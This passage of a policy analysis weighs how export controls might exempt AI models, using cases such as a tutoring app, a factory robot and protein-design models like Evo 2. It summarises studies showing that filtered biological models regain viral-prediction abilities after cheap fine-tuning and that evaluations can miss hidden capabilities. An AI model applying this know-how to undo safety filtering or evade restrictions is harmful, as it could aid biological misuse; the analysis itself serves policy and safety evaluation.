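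The app does need a real restriction, though. A laptop that connects to one website can do nothing else online, but a tutoring app may be little more than a general model with an instruction to discuss only mathematics. A pupil who got around the instruction could use the whole model, and officials could not assume that the developer's other safeguards would stop a dangerous request. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, which introduces a test of how models respond to hazardous biology questions, found that models vary hugely in what they refuse. It also found that a model can become safer without refusing more harmless questions, so requiring better safeguards need not make the app less useful to pupils.

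The app might not need an exclusion. Mayer Brown points to three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The letter to Anthropic departed from that position by treating remote access to a model as a release. If BIS returned to the older view, the control would not apply to the app, whatever its purpose. Under the newer view, any AI service with foreign customers could need a licence, so a product exclusion would matter a great deal to companies that build on frontier models.

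### The factory robot

BIS also names robotics among the products outside 5A002.a, so a robot maker might expect the same treatment as the maker of the app. A literal copy of paragraph a.4 would provide it, because that paragraph controls a product only when encryption serves a secondary function, and the robot's model serves its main function, factory work. The robot would be released with a complete frontier model inside it, and anyone could send the weights abroad by buying a robot and exporting it.

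This result is acceptable for encryption, because someone who removed the encryption chip from a vending machine would have roughly what is already in a phone. But copying frontier weights out of a robot would give someone a model that its developer may have refused to sell. The product exclusion therefore depends on whether the stored model would be controlled on its own, regardless of the function it serves.

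To answer that question, the exporter has to check the rest of the list. Paragraph a.4 requires the same check, which works because the encryption list already has rules for mobile phones and web browsers. If a list covered every general model, a robot that ran only the small model would stay controlled too. The product exclusion therefore needs something like the capability limit to determine which stored models matter. With both, the robot's maker could avoid the control by installing a weaker model, or by having the robot call the frontier model over a network as the tutoring app does.

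### The small general model

The product exclusion does not cover the small model, which is not a finished product and has no single application. The encryption rule treats a laptop the same way, but this treatment is too strict for a model that can do little harm.

The capability limit releases the small model from control only because it disqualifies only hazardous functions, such as breaking into networks. If it disqualified general-purpose models, as the encryption rule disqualifies computers, the small model would fail the function test however harmless it was.

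The function test then matters little. Function is irrelevant above the limit, and below it the test catches only models that someone built for a hazardous purpose but that scored poorly. The best reason for a government to worry about a hacking model with a low score is that the score may be wrong. A developer who set out to build an attack tool may have given it skills that the official evaluation doesn't measure, or may have stopped training just below the limit. The function test is therefore a backup for an unreliable measurement. A government could make function matter more by setting two limits and using function to decide only the cases between them, much as the chip rule combines purpose with performance.

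Under the absence test, the exporter of the small model would also have to show that a customer could not cheaply train it to be dangerous. A weak model might pass easily if it lacks the general skill to benefit from extra training, but the exporter would have to train it further to find out.

### Protein design and other specialised biological models

The product exclusion releases the protein-design model from control because designing proteins for medicines is a specific and plainly legitimate purpose. But a model's function is the least reliable guide to its hazard in this case.

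RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* summarises an earlier assessment of how 57 leading biological AI tools could be misused. The assessors rated 13 tools Red, meaning high concern, and 15 Amber, meaning they should be reviewed case by case. Several of the Red tools had capabilities such as predicting which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen escape the immune system, which vaccine developers want to know and someone planning an attack might also want to know.

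Protein-design software can also rework a dangerous protein so that its genetic sequence looks unfamiliar. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for dangerous requests, and its makers have had to update it to catch these reworked sequences. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) tested four updated programs on reworked sequences cut into short pieces. Two reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA), and upgrades improved the other two. The danger posed by a design model therefore depends partly on outside defences, which can improve while the model stays the same.

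The best-known specialised model is Evo 2, which works with DNA, not just proteins. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), its developers trained it on over 9.3 trillion nucleotides from more than 128,000 genomes and published the weights. They left out viruses that infect people and other complex organisms, but users can extend what the model does. ScienceBlog reports that researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on thousands of genomes of phages, viruses that infect bacteria, and produced 285 designs for new ones. Sixteen worked, replicating and suppressing their target bacteria. Phages don't infect people and may become useful treatments, but the result shows that a specialised model with some extra training can design a working virus.

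Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested whether a user could put back what Evo 2's developers had left out. They used the version with seven billion weights. In one test, the model ranked mutations in human viruses by their effect, and the researchers compared its ranking with laboratory results. A correlation of 0 would mean no relation, and 1 identical rankings. The original model scored 0.034. After 28.9 hours of further training on an H100, a common AI chip, it scored 0.164, close to the score of a model whose developers had not filtered out such viruses.

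A score of 0.164 is still low, and other results were mixed. When Wei and colleagues trained Evo 2 on most of the species in a group of closely related viruses, it needed only 0.72 hours of training to predict the sequences of the left-out species as well as it predicted harmless DNA. Training helped much less with more distant relatives. For example, training on other herpesviruses did not significantly improve predictions for the branch of the family that includes herpes simplex. An attacker would therefore need data on the right kind of virus or a close relative.

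*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* offers a cleaner comparison, because researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere trained the same protein models with and without viral proteins. The models came in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. In the largest, removing viral proteins lowered the average correlation on 31 tests of viral mutations by 0.124 and left performance on other proteins almost unchanged. Most of the loss was on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. On the family that includes influenza, the loss was only 0.018.

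The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing proteins. Recovering the ability to predict viral protein sequences took at most 20 hours on an H100, or about $79, even for the largest model. Recovering its performance on mutations took less than a third of that computing. Larger models needed more computing, so filtering might protect a much larger one better. These figures exclude the work of finding suitable sequences, but most of the sequences are public.

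On this evidence, a protein-design model would fail the absence test even if its developer had filtered the data. Some developers have cited filtering as a reason for publishing their weights, according to AISI's summary of the study, *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). The absence test could also be too strict. The study measured models' performance on tasks involving viral proteins, and no benchmark yet links such scores to the ability to cause harm. A government might control a useful medical tool because a customer could cheaply restore an ability that nobody had shown to be dangerous.

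How the capability limit applies to this model depends on what officials measure. A limit on training computation would almost certainly miss it. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models, and the training computation that developers reported ranged from 10^17 to 10^24 operations. The largest specialised training runs were about a hundred times smaller than those of frontier models. Epoch AI also thinks that data limits progress in this field more than computation does. A test of general knowledge would also miss the model, which may be unable to answer a question in English. Only a test of specific biological skills would be relevant.

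These models also get much less scrutiny than chatbots. Epoch AI found documented safeguards for 95 per cent of frontier language models but 1.4 per cent of the other models in its database. An exclusion for narrow functions would exempt the models whose developers have taken the fewest precautions.

General and specialised models can also be used together. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in its brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that general-purpose AI agents can already choose and operate several biological tools. The forum expects the agents may also help people restore abilities that a tool's developer has filtered out. A general model and a protein-design model might each fall below a government's limit, yet an amateur with both could do things that neither would allow alone.

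### When a customer changes the function

All three designs keep the security-testing model subject to export controls, because BIS already lists its new function under information security and the model is meant to have the hazardous capability. But the customer in that case is already abroad, and the developer exported the small general model correctly because the capability limit excluded it from control.

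Fine-tuning of this kind is routine. In Epoch AI's database, 253 of the biological models, about one in five, are fine-tuned from existing models. Fine-tuning is also cheap. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data of a language model with 6.9 billion weights. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* estimates that a training run to undo the effect of this filtering would take about ten hours on an H200 chip and cost about $50.

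The estimate assumes that the customer has suitable training text and knows how to fine-tune a model, which is not always true. It also concerns knowledge of biology, and turning a model into a good penetration tester might take more, such as practice networks to attack. Computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so the same run on a model a hundred times the size might cost around $5,000, which a security company or a criminal group could easily afford.

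Most proposed rules on fine-tuning measure computation, so they can cover a company that uses a great deal of it to make a model more capable, but they would miss a change in function that takes very little. Training a model of 6.9 billion weights on 305 million tokens takes 6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million operations, or about 1.3 × 10^19, by the formula that BIS used in entry 4E091. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which its sponsors have since revised, adds fine-tuning to the original training and sets a threshold of 10^26 operations for the total. This run would use about one eight-millionth of that.

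The encryption rules exclude some smart cards only if nobody can reprogram them, a condition that published weights could hardly meet. A government could instead release a model from control only if changing it into something hazardous would cost more than a stated sum. Judging by the two estimates above, neither the largest protein model nor the filtered language model would qualify even if that sum were only $100, provided the customer had the data.

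### Published proposals for exempting models by capability

Several published proposals resemble the capability limit or the absence test. The closest to the absence test was in an early version of California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The bill included a "limited duty exemption" from its other requirements, meant for models without hazardous capabilities. However, developers would have decided whether their own models qualified, and could have done so before training them.

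Later versions of the bill relied more on numbers. According to LawAI, the May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much computation in 2024. The second condition was meant to catch models that reached the same ability with less computation. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced this condition with a requirement that training must have cost over $100 million. As a result, the rule would have exempted more models over time instead of covering more. The governor vetoed the final bill.

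The 2023 executive order is the most useful precedent for the protein-design model. Its reporting duties had a general threshold of 10^26 operations, but the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. The order therefore treated a narrow biological purpose as a reason for more attention. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act text applies only to models "designed for generality of output", so it would not cover a protein-design model of any size. In this respect the bill follows the encryption rule, which controls laptops but releases specialised machines.

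The case for exempting weaker models rests largely on reducing the burden of regulation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that thresholds often spare some companies from burdensome rules to encourage innovation, and let regulators concentrate on the few that need attention. In comments on a draft of that report, LawAI recommended using training computation as a first filter, along with exemptions and tiers of requirements, and called capability evaluations a particularly promising addition.

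A capability limit could be absolute, or it could depend on what people can already get elsewhere. Hoefer (2026) argues in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that this choice will decide how far AI controls extend. Under an absolute limit, a sensitive capability is enough to justify control. Under what Hoefer calls an incremental-risk approach, officials ask whether the model materially adds to what an adversary could already do, and controls would be rare. The argument for this approach is that controlling a common capability hurts American companies without denying much to anyone. However, a government can't take a capability back once it has spread, so waiting for proof that a model adds something new may mean acting too late.

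Hoefer also doubts that agencies have the expertise to compare each new model with everything available worldwide. An absolute limit is easier to administer, so officials may choose it even if it is the worse policy. The FRONTIER Act text includes a partly incremental rule, under which a risk does not count if it comes from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form. But the information has to be accessible from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer could not rely on a rival's chatbot giving the same answer.

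Another option is to vary who can use a model. NTI, a non-profit group that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes a framework for biological AI tools in *Safeguarding against global catastrophe*. It has several risk levels, tiers of access, and checks that users are legitimate, and it aims to reduce misuse while preserving the tools' benefits. This approach suits the protein-design model better than a choice between release and control, because a vaccine laboratory could keep using the full version. It would do little to control a model whose weights are already public.

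### Unreliable tests and ageing limits

Any exclusion based on capability needs a reliable way to measure capability, and current methods are weak. LawAI notes that good benchmarks for general-purpose models are notoriously hard to create, and that developers can usually measure a model's capabilities only after training it. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* adds that in biology, results from different companies are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concluded that the evaluations it reviewed "only tell us a limited amount" and did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons.

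A test can also miss abilities that don't appear in a model's output. Besides retraining Evo 2, Wei and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to its internal calculations. The statistical model could predict the effects of viral mutations about as well as a model whose training data included the viruses, although Evo 2's ordinary output had suggested that it contained almost no information about them. An official who tested only the output would have released Evo 2 in the mistaken belief that it lacked this information.

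Testing is still useful, even though these problems make a single sharp limit hard to defend. A model that fails every test after serious attempts to draw out its abilities is probably safer than one that passes them. A government centre in the United States already tests frontier models, but in Hoefer's view the country lacks a published standard for which results would lead to which restrictions.

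Limits can also go out of date quickly. In the 1990s the United States controlled supercomputers according to how many operations per second they could theoretically perform. According to LawAI, ordinary computers soon became fast enough to fall under the controls, and the Clinton administration had to revise the threshold repeatedly. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

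The supercomputer limits at first became too strict, but limits on training computation are more likely to become too lenient, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computation. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) lists four: extensive fine-tuning, training a model on the output of another, enlarging an existing model, and letting a model use more computation when it answers. Under the FRONTIER Act text, officials would have reviewed the threshold at least every two years, but they could only have raised it. This would have let them exempt models that turned out to be harmless, but not cover a smaller model that turned out to be dangerous.

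A limit on hazardous capability would hold up better as training becomes more efficient, because it applies to what a model can do. It would still need regular revision, because the danger of a given capability can change. For example, better screening of DNA orders might make a given skill in protein design less dangerous, and an advance in laboratory automation might make it more dangerous.

### How developers describe their models

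AI developers would have the same reason as encryption companies to describe their products narrowly, and Evo 2 could be described either broadly or narrowly. Arc Institute's chief technology officer compared it to "an operating system kernel", on which people could build many applications, and one of its lead scientists praised its "generalist understanding of the tree of life". The encryption list names operating systems, so an official who took the comparison seriously would treat Evo 2 as a general-purpose item. A lawyer could just as truthfully call it a tool for analysing DNA, and under the FRONTIER Act text that description might help exclude it.

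The product exclusion is the most vulnerable to relabelling, because a developer could sell one general model under a dozen names, just as a company could sell the same messaging software under different names to garages and plumbers. Requiring that the model be usable only for its stated application offers some protection, provided that officials check this. A capability limit gives developers an incentive to keep a model just below the limit without making it much safer.

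Describing a model carefully would help a developer least under the absence test, because the developer has to show what a recipient can and cannot do. But a developer that chooses its own tests can choose easy ones. The FRONTIER Act text would have had licensed organisations, independent of the AI industry, assess the largest developers' safety measures. Before releasing a model from control, a government could have similar organisations try, within a fixed budget, to break the exporter's blocks or retrain the model.
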